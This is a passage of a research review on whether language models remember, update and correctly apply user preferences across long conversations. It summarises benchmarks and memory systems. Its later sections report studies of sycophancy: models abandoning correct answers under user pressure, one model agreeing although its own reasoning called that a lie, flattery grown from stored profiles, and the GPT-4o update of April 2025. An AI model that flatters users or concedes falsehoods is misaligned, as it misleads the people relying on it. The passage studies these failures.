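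Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit and the histories longer. Of two 142,000-token histories, the one with much of its unrelated conversation at the end led to lower scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did clearly better than the other five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but their scores also fell the most as the task got harder. Guo and colleagues think the other models may hardly have used the preferences in the first place.

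RealPref also contains 300 preferences that the user never expresses but that follow from ones they do. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may well want eco-friendly cleaning products. All the models did worse on these unexpressed preferences. A reminder helped, and several models then scored higher on them than on expressed preferences without a reminder.

### Many requirements, and requirements for one occasion only

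After several rounds, a model may have to follow many of a user's requests at once. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark that keeps adding, changing and removing requirements, such as limits on length or format, while a simulated user moves between topics and returns to old ones. Conversations have no fixed length and end when the simulated user runs out of patience, after the model fails three turns in a row.

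| Model | Turns before the user gave up | Turns with every requirement met | Average share of such turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 38.6% |

GPT-5 met 88.6% of the individual requirements, but a turn counts as a success only if the model meets all of them. If a model meets each of three requirements 89% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three about 70% of the time. After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one fully right 29.1% of the time. The stopping rule lowers that figure, because every conversation has to end with three failures in a row. Even so, the next draft after a user complains may well still be wrong.

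Some preferences apply only in certain situations, like the organiser's taste for jokes in invitations but not in letters to the council. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who works with Dr. Chen, who objects to computer simulations in proofs, and Dr. Park, who encourages them. The researcher never states this as a rule, but complains about drafts until they suit the colleague in question. The model then receives eight earlier sessions and a new request that mentions Dr. Chen, and has to work out what the researcher will want.

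The benchmark has 756 such histories. In a third of them, another person or situation calls for the opposite preference, and in another third, the user previously wanted the opposite in the same situation. All ten models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, missed over a third of what the user wanted (recall below 65%), and more than half of what they inferred was wrong or irrelevant (precision below 50%). Models that inferred preferences better also tended to write answers that suited the user better (correlation of 0.764).

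### Remembering a preference without using it

A model may infer a preference correctly but not use it in its answer. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) uses separate tests of whether a model remembers a preference and whether it acts on it, for each of 1,000 preferences. For example, if a user has mentioned hay fever, the memory test has them ask, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the other test, they ask for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. The model passes this second test only if its answer takes more account of the allergy than the same model's answer without any memory of the user.

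GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the preferences that users had stated directly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5%. But GPT-4o acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled, and Gemini on 71.9%. When results for directly and indirectly expressed preferences were averaged, even the best of 16 systems used no more than about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. The measure may be slightly too strict, because remembering a preference can do little to improve an answer that would have suited the user anyway.

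The models used preferences related to health the least, and mistakes with these can do the most harm. Acting on a health-related preference often takes an extra step of reasoning. A model has to infer that someone with hay fever should avoid a meadow in bloom, whereas it can act on a taste for Thai food by suggesting a Thai restaurant.

Feng and colleagues then examined 722 failures of Mem0 to find the cause. Mem0 is a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and, in this test, passed them to GPT-4o-mini. They first gave the model the original conversation in which the preference appeared. That fixed 30.7% of the failures, so in those cases the system had not retrieved the right information. For the rest, they stated the preference outright. That fixed another 53.0%, where the model had not drawn the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model did not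 follow the preference even when it was stated outright. Even so, Mem0's extracted facts raised the share of remembered preferences that GPT-4o-mini used to 54.6%, from 16.3% when it had the whole history in its context window.

### Why the scores differ so much

A model can score 99% on one of these tests and under 10% on another, largely because the tests measure different things. PrefEval deliberately uses questions where the obvious answer conflicts with the user's preference. Outside such a test, a user who dislikes jazz and asks about Oslo would rarely notice that the model had forgotten the preference.

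Scores also depend on the form of the question. When Guo and colleagues gave models the same questions with four answers to choose from, the models scored far above the 25% expected by chance. When the models had to say whether a single answer was suitable, many scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. For example, if a user dislikes crowds, three of the four answers may involve crowds, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. Free-form answers showed the differences between models most clearly and are closest to ordinary use.

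Some of the performance loss that researchers attribute to conversation has other causes. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeats the experiment with split requests on systems that look up documents before answering. For some of these systems, much of the loss appeared even when all the pieces of the question came in one message. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

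### Getting a conversation back on track

The simplest remedy is to repeat what the user has said. Laban and colleagues had the simulated user restate every earlier detail at each turn, which raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%. A single full restatement at the end raised it to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it scored when given the whole request at once. This second method also requires identifying the last turn, which a real system cannot do.

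Restating everything is risky once the user has changed their mind, because it repeats the old wishes too. Tack and colleagues therefore gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of only what the user currently wanted. After two switches of task, the summary raised the model's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%. Accuracy on the original problem was 80%, so even a correct summary did not fully cancel the effect of the outdated text around it. Asking the model to list the current conditions itself also helped, but less.

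Chen and colleagues use a form of self-distillation to train models to ignore rejected and outdated ideas in a conversation. One copy of the model receives the whole conversation, while a frozen copy receives a single message stating only the final request. Training moves the first copy's word probabilities towards the frozen copy's. Across four small models, this raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary training on example answers.

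Sometimes the fault is a single misreading. A user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes the opposite, so every flight it suggests is wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a method, Loci, that looks for the faulty note after the user rejects a suggestion. It considers every flight $x$ that the user might want. If $x$ is the right one, every note that rules it out must be wrong. The probability that note $i$ is wrong is therefore the total belief in the flights it excludes:

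$$c_i = \sum_{x \text{ excluded by note } i} b(x)$$

Suppose the notes are "before 6 p.m.", "non-stop" and "under $200". Given the rejection, the system assigns 70% probability to flights that conflict only with the time limit, 20% to flights that conflict only with "non-stop", and 10% to flights that conflict with both the time and price limits. Each note's score is the total probability of the flights that conflict with it, so the scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Loci deletes a note with a very high score, asks the user about one with a middle score, and otherwise continues.

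In conversations between language models, this method needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns after a failure than the best alternative in each of four domains. It requires a list of everything the user might want, which exists for flights but not for invitations. It also assumes that the user wanted the same flight all along, so it would treat a change of mind as a misunderstanding.

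## Do models notice when a user's preferences have changed?

Suppose the party organiser returns the next summer for another invitation. She has since told the chatbot that the neighbour who always ran the barbecue died in the spring, and that the street wants to remember him at the party. She never says that she no longer wants puns, but a friend would probably leave them out. A model that goes only by her stated preferences will include them, because her last instruction about jokes was to put them back.

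Models handle it fairly well when a user explicitly corrects a detail. If the user only reports an event, the model has to infer both that a preference has changed and what the new preference is.

Ordinary chat logs don't record when or why a user's taste changed, so they are of little use for studying whether models notice the change. Many benchmarks either keep preferences fixed or have the user announce the change. When a model fails one of these benchmarks, researchers can't tell whether it forgot what the user said or remembered it but didn't draw the right conclusion from it.

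### Writing the preferences before the conversations

Li and colleagues designed *HorizonBench* to separate these two failures. They decide what an invented user wants at each point in time, and only then generate conversations to match:

1. A language model invents a life event that suits the user's profile and would plausibly change several preferences at once. It records the new value of each preference and a reason for the change.
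2. The model writes about six months of conversations between the user and an assistant. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference. The assistant in these conversations may use only what the user has already revealed.
3. For a later conversation, the model writes five versions of the assistant's next reply, each based on a different value of the same preference. If the preference has changed, one version follows the old value.
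4. Five language models try to pick the right reply without the full history. The researchers keep only the questions that all five get wrong.

This filter removed more than 90% of the candidates and left 4,245 questions about 360 users. In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each generated a third of the users. The average history has 163,000 tokens, about as many as a 400-page book. The user last expressed the tested preference at least 30 days before the test.

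One of the invented users is Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen. She likes its image of artisans restoring a temple mural and asks for more stories like that. Her restaurant then has a fire, and later she wins a national heritage award. By the end of November, according to the generator's records, she wants step-by-step plans instead of stories. In December, on the eve of a radio debate about the rezoning of her block, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The model being tested has to choose among five replies:

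- a story in which she walks to City Hall at dawn (the old preference);
- three steps, with an opening line, an example and a compromise to propose (the right answer);
- a series of questions to reflect on;
- quick tips, such as keeping water nearby;
- sympathy and an invitation to breathe together.

Any of these might suit a nervous speaker, so the model has to choose based on what it knows about her. But a fire and an award would not obviously make someone prefer plans to stories, so Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer the new values. For each of 60 questions, three annotators saw the old value and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then chose among the five possible values. A majority chose the recorded new value for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 70.0%.

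People can infer most of these changes, though the annotators had an easier task than the models because they knew which preference to consider and read one conversation instead of a book's worth. On roughly one question in eight, the majority did not reach the official answer, and a model that "fails" such a question may have a different but reasonable view of the user.

### What the scores of 25 models show

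The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

Most of the models' errors have some cause other than changed preferences, such as the difficulty of recovering any preference from such a long history. On average, the models were right 25.1% of the time when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it had not. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points.

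The filter explains how a model can do worse than chance. It removes every question whose right answer looks best to a model that hasn't seen the history, so the right answers to the remaining questions tend to look unattractive. A model that ignores the history and picks the reply that sounds best will score below 20%. GPT-5 mini scored 13.3% even on unchanged preferences. The absolute scores depend heavily on how strict the filter is. When Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five filter models got wrong, the average rose by 11.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%.

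The models' choice of wrong answers is a better test. If their errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies, 25% of those errors would follow the old preference. The average was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. Since the models got about three-quarters of the changed questions wrong, there were roughly three extra outdated answers per 100 changed questions. These extra errors were unevenly distributed.

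| Model that generated the questions | Number of questions | Gap between changed and unchanged preferences | Share of wrong answers that follow the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

Nearly all of the excess comes from questions written by o3, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. Perhaps o3 made the outdated replies more tempting, or its users expressed their old preferences more memorably. The gap in accuracy is small but similar for all three generators, so it is the more reliable result.

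In a further test, Li and colleagues shortened the histories to about 95,000 tokens and tested preferences within two weeks of the user's last mention of them. Accuracy on unchanged preferences rose from 28.9% to 31.4%. Accuracy on changed preferences stayed about the same, and the old preference accounted for 47.7% of wrong answers. A shorter gap between mention and test therefore does not seem to make models less likely to follow the old preference, although the two sets of questions were different.

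Repeating the new value more often doesn't reliably help either. In about two-thirds of the histories, more conversations expressed the new value than the old one. On the questions from o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models did worse on these histories than on those where the old value appeared more often.

### The same questions with only the relevant conversations

When a model has a long history to work from, it can miss the relevant conversations or misunderstand them. To find out which happens, Li and colleagues made a second version of 200 questions about changed preferences, keeping only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. In a third version, the user also said outright what had changed. Two newer models answered all three versions.

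| What the model read | Typical length | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 tokens | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 tokens | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 5,300 tokens | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing about 95% of the text did not help either model, but adding one sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Apparently, the models had the evidence in their input but did not draw the conclusion from it.

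For GPT-6 Astra, two controls support this explanation. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it still added 16.9 points, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made almost no difference. Gemini 4 Argon's results are harder to interpret because the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the inbox sentence added 4.6, so part of its gain from the stated change may be due to chance.

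Failing to infer the change also can't be the whole problem, because GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time once the user had stated the change. Another difficulty is matching a preference to a reply. When Li and colleagues showed the two models one reply at a time, with a list of the five values, each model named the value behind the reply in about 82% of cases. The old preference also keeps some of its influence, and accounted for about half of both models' wrong answers even after the user stated the change.

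*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 2,000 dialogues that test whether models can disregard outdated information. Models did well when they had nothing to disregard, but much worse when they did. Models with better memories were not correspondingly better at disregarding what no longer applied.

This may help to explain the small average effect across the 25 models. A model that can't recall a user's preferences has to guess, so its errors spread over all four wrong replies. A model with a good memory recognises one of those replies as one the user used to like. When given the full history, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference in 41% of its wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon in 53%, compared with an average of 29.2%. The comparison is rough, because the history contained clear evidence of the old preference for all 200 questions. Still,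 better recall alone may increase the share of errors that come from outdated preferences.

### Why searching the history does not help

A common way to handle a long history is to search it and give the model only the passages most relevant to the current request. Li and colleagues tried a keyword search, two searches by meaning, and selecting the latest messages. Each method passed ten messages to the model, and all four lowered accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences with the full history and between 40.3% and 42.8% with ten messages.

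The search fails because it looks for text that resembles the request. When Mei Ling Chen asks for a confidence boost, the closest matches are likely to be earlier requests for encouragement, including those from when she wanted stories, while the conversation about the fire has little in common with her request. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while a random draw of ten messages would have included it for 22.1%. Keyword search found a statement of the current preference for 35.9% of questions, slightly more than the 31.4% expected from a random draw. With ten messages instead of the full history, the share of wrong answers that followed the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

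Ten messages are a small sample of a history of more than 4,000, and retrieving more would find the event more often. But the test with only the relevant conversations suggests that this would not be enough. Even if the search found the message about the fire, the model would still have to work out how the fire affects the way she wants to be encouraged.

Systems that take notes during the conversations must decide what matters before they know what the user will ask. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with the memory system Mem0, compared with 19.3% with the full history. Li and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant conversations and write up to 400 words of notes, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. When the models answered from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, well below their scores when they reread the conversations. A model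 that doesn't notice a change while reading probably writes down the old preference, and may leave out the event that could have helped it correct the mistake later.

### When a new fact undermines an old one

A change in the organiser's circumstances can also make a stored fact useless, even if her taste stays the same. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later asks for advice about a leg broken playing basketball. The user never mentions cycling again, but an assistant planning next week's commute should not suggest it.

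Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both remarks concern the same thing, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one area affects another, like the broken leg. The researchers ask three separate questions about each scenario. The first is simply whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an everyday request, such as for a weekly commute plan, that the model can answer well only if it takes the change into account.

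The first figure in each table cell is for changes to the same thing, and the second is for knock-on effects. CUPMem is a memory system that Chao and colleagues built on the older GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Says that the old fact no longer holds | Rejects a request that assumes it | Takes the change into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |
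| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models without a memory system, averaging 55.2%. It nearly always recognised that someone with a new apartment in Portland had left Seattle, but it often went along with a request that assumed the person still lived in Seattle. Almost every system did worse at working out the knock-on effects of a change.

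The scores for rejecting an assumption probably make the models look worse than they are. A model has some reason to believe the latest message when it says that the user rides every day, and a maintenance plan does no harm to someone with a broken leg. Some of the inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, the assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland because they found a scorpion in their boot during dry heat, but this could also happen on holiday. The everyday requests are the fairest test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed 45% of the knock-on effects in them.

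LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56.1% of those wrongly. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new fact. In 60.5% of cases, the old fact was among the three existing entries it compared with the new one, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for revision. Both facts then stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

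CUPMem tries to settle the conflict at that point:

1. When a session ends, a language model extracts anything that might change what the system believes about the user.
2. The system looks for older memories that the news could affect, including those in other areas of the user's life. A health problem, for example, leads it to check the user's routines.
3. The language model decides whether each of these memories still holds, is out of date, has a replacement or has become uncertain.
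4. When the user makes a request, the system relies only on memories that still hold, and it rejects assumptions based on outdated ones.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on everyday requests, CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no memory system. Telling a weaker model that a user no longer cycles is apparently not enough for it to plan a sensible commute. The checking also uses many tokens. *TRACE* (2026), which tests a rival memory system on some of the same scenarios, puts CUPMem's use at 1.9 to 2.1 million tokens, with little difference between early and late changes.

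### A new taste or a different situation?

A cyclist with a broken leg may be riding again in three months. Mei Ling Chen may have wanted stories because of her breakup and a plan because of her debate, without any lasting change in her taste. In that case, the system has to learn which style suits which situation, rather than replace one preference with the other.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, argue that situations matter more than lasting traits. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, every post from a different forum, and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author. This gave each post scores for 26 characteristics, such as neuroticism or appetite for risk. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people:

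$$\text{stable share} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{trait})}{\text{Var}(\text{trait}) + \text{Var}(\text{state}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The stable share was 26% to 28%, depending on the method. Harry and colleagues attribute the rest to differences within the same person.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the formula counts measurement error as variation within a person. The researchers also acknowledge that their estimate of stable differences includes some chance variation, because it averages only three posts per person. If people had no lasting traits and their posts varied at random with a variance of 1, the three-post averages would still have a variance of 1/3. An uncorrected estimate would then put the stable share at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%, almost the figure in the study. The result may therefore mean either that people change with the situation or that GPT-4o's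 readings of single posts are too noisy to reveal anyone's traits.

Harry and colleagues respond to the second possibility by pointing out that the scores differ between forums in expected ways, with more neuroticism in a forum about suicide and more concern for security in one about personal finance. So the scores contain some real information. But their two methods for extracting features from the posts hardly agreed on how the posts compared on any one characteristic, with an average correlation of 0.06.

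Harry and colleagues also tested whether models adapt to a user's state. GPT-4o and two smaller models answered 127 questions with six descriptions of the user, from distressed and vulnerable to driven and assertive. Adding any description changed the answers somewhat, but the choice of description made little difference. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between answers to different users averaged 0.77 to 0.85. But this measure mainly reflects content, and they say that a good teacher would give an anxious student and a confident one the same information in a different tone. The test shows that these older models changed little of what they said, but it can't show whether they changed their tone enough.

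Training alone may not correct this, because reward models also differ in how they adjust their scores for a user's state. When the researchers added the description of the distressed user, one reward model scored the same answers higher and two others scored them lower.

### How often an event changes what people want

How readily a model should infer a change depends on how often events change preferences. Li and colleagues' study offers some evidence. Its 160 participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, they described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later.

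For 470 events that went ahead, the researchers counted how often two to five of the six ratings moved by a given amount.

| Smallest movement that counts as a change | Share of events |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Li and colleagues chose a threshold of three points for *HorizonBench*, which gives the figure of 17.5%. The table shows how much the figure depends on that choice. The calculation also includes changes that would have happened without the event, and people rarely give exactly the same ratings twice. On the other hand, it covers only events that participants had expected, which leaves out fires and most deaths. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

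On average, 2.6 of the six preferences changed in the events that passed the threshold. A given preference therefore changed markedly after about 8% of events (0.175 × 2.6 / 6). The true rate is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out events that changed only one preference or all six. Even so, a model given no information beyond the event will usually be right to keep the old preference. In *HorizonBench*, by contrast, most questions concern a preference that has changed. A model trained to do well on it could become too quick to abandon preferences, although the questions about unchanged ones would penalise this to some extent.

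Some events are much stronger evidence of a changed preference than others. A neighbour's death is more likely than a new job to change whether the organiser wants jokes in a party invitation. When an event makes a change likely but not certain, the old preference is what Dey and colleagues call uncertain, and the system can ask about it. The chatbot could ask the organiser whether this year's invitation should mention her neighbour, and her answer would probably also show whether she still wants the puns.

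## When does adapting to the user do harm?

If the organiser wants puns in this year's invitation, the chatbot should write them, even if her neighbours won't like them, because that choice is hers. But she also asks questions whose answers don't depend on her preferences, such as whether a barbecue is safe in a tent.

Suppose the chatbot opens the invitation with a pun about sausages and she replies, "No, I don't like that." It should drop the pun. She then mentions that she will put the barbecue inside the party tent if it rains, and the chatbot warns her about fire and carbon monoxide. She replies, "No, I don't like that." She has given no reason to think the warning is wrong, so the chatbot should stand by it. Her reply shows that she wants to keep the food dry, so the chatbot could suggest cooking in the open and serving in the tent. Later it proposes ending the party at nine because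 of the children, and she gives the same reply. The chatbot has given its reason, and the decision is hers, so it should write down the time she prefers.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) turns distinctions like these into rules for scoring conversations. A model should keep a well-supported position when the user merely insists or gets upset, but change it when the user brings relevant evidence. It should also leave personal decisions to the user and acknowledge what the user feels, even when it disagrees with them.

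### How often do models give up a correct answer?

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how long models resist a user who is wrong. A language model plays a user who is sure of a false belief, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user opens with a question that assumes this, then objects to each reply in one sentence and never concedes. The tested model has collapsed when it asserts the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. A second set of questions rests on stereotypes about groups of people. The table shows the share of 100 questions of each kind on which a model had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

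| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures for each model include two to eight questions that it answered wrongly from the start. Few people would argue about traffic lights for 24 messages, so the results at turn 5 are closer to ordinary use. These results also depend on how skilfully the user argues. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false facts by turn 5, but on only 20% when the user's objections were fixed in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

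The models often gave in while their reasoning still contained the right answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the weight sensors at turn 12, after reasoning that agreement would be a lie and planning a correction that it then left out. Among the models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the kind of question. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position most often, 44.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% for plain objections.

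However, a model that changes its answer has not always given in to the user. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed the same conversations with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection. It showed its working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections, and most of those recalculations reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without any written work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Simply counting changed answers would make both models look sycophantic.

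The effect of an objection also depends on its form. On moral questions, an opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect (21.7 points against 13.1). Across ten models, a model's rank under one kind of pressure barely predicted its rank under the other. Pressure also has the most effect when a model is undecided. An opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its own answers had been most evenly split.

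For some models, pushback does more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up a right answer 42% to 43% of the time after an objection, but corrected a wrong one only 12.5% to 14% of the time. Correcting a wrong answer is harder because the model has to find the right one, while a model that starts with the right answer gives it up by switching to any other.

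### Does a longer shared history make it worse?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 students, who sent about 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten accounts of everyday quarrels, adapted from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's real conversations, or with a short profile drawn from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

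| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, the profile increased sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may account for part of the effect. But products that keep notes on their users do something similar, so written profiles that make a model cheaper to run and easier to correct may also make it more flattering. *PersistBench* (2026) similarly found that removing stored memories from the prompts of five models substantially reduced sycophancy, although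 the models still failed about 30% of the time.

The length of a conversation has a smaller effect. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable after long synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, but GPT 5.1 hardly changed in response to the students' own history. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes 80,433 trials by another researcher, Prasad, in which length had a reliable effect only on models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the earlier conversation consisted of agreement or correction mattered more.

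Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political issues. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could guess those views correctly. So a model that understands its user better can slant information more effectively. The user may not notice, because the answer doesn't look like flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

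The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

User ratings are a useful training signal, but giving them too much weight can train a model to flatter, even if nobody intends it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

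Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when the metrics are good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI made these promises within a week of the rollback, so they don't show how well the new process works.

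### When a preference turns up in the wrong place

A system can also do harm by applying a real, current preference in the wrong place. The organiser likes jokes, but if the chatbot puts one in her letter asking the council to close the road, it has over-personalized. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) looked for the step where this goes wrong.

Each of their test cases combines a request with several stored preferences, some of which suit the situation and some of which don't. In one condition, the model only labelled each preference "apply" or "suppress". In another, it only wrote the answer. In a third, it labelled the preferences and then wrote the answer in the same reply. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how far it reflected the unsuitable preferences. The table shows results for one of the three datasets. The last column shows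 results for a remedy, in which the model labels the preferences in a separate call and then receives those labels with the request.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences correctly labelled, labels only | Correctly labelled, answer also required | Leakage when answering directly | Leakage with a separate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 3.32 |
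| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.06 |

Gemma correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences when labelling was its only task, but it used nearly all of them when it answered without labelling first. Labelling first reduced the use of unsuitable preferences, but the labels were less accurate because the model also had to answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed wrong labels more often than it ignored right ones.

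To see what the extra task does, the researchers read the model's leaning at the moment it chooses a label:

$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress})$$

Telling the model that it would have to write an answer raised $s$ even before it had written any of it. Telling it to write a fixed phrase such as "Task completed" had little or no such effect, so the rise isn't caused by simply having a second task. For the smallest model, the average rise on this dataset was 3.03, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 21. If the model would otherwise favour "suppress" by 4 to 1, it now favours "apply" by about 5 to 1. Unsuitable preferences still score lower than suitable ones, so the model can tell them apart about as well as before, but many unsuitable ones now score high enough that it favours applying them. Jang and colleagues don't establish the cause of this bias, but perhaps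 training rewards answers that visibly use whatever the prompt supplies.

If the whole scale has shifted, moving it back should help. The researchers measured the average rise on a fifth of the cases and subtracted it from $s$ in the rest. In those remaining cases, the smallest model then suppressed 71% of the unsuitable preferences, up from 15%. On a second dataset, the figure rose from 55% to 70%, while the share of suitable preferences that the model applied fell from 66% to 63%.

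This correction requires access to the model's probabilities and a separate estimate for each model and dataset. Deciding in a separate call requires neither, and on the dataset in the table it also kept or improved the use of suitable preferences. On the other two datasets, leakage stayed between about 4.5 and 6.2, so the extra call is far from a complete fix. It would also do little about outdated preferences, which models tend to keep following even when given evidence of the change.

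### Changing the user instead of the answer

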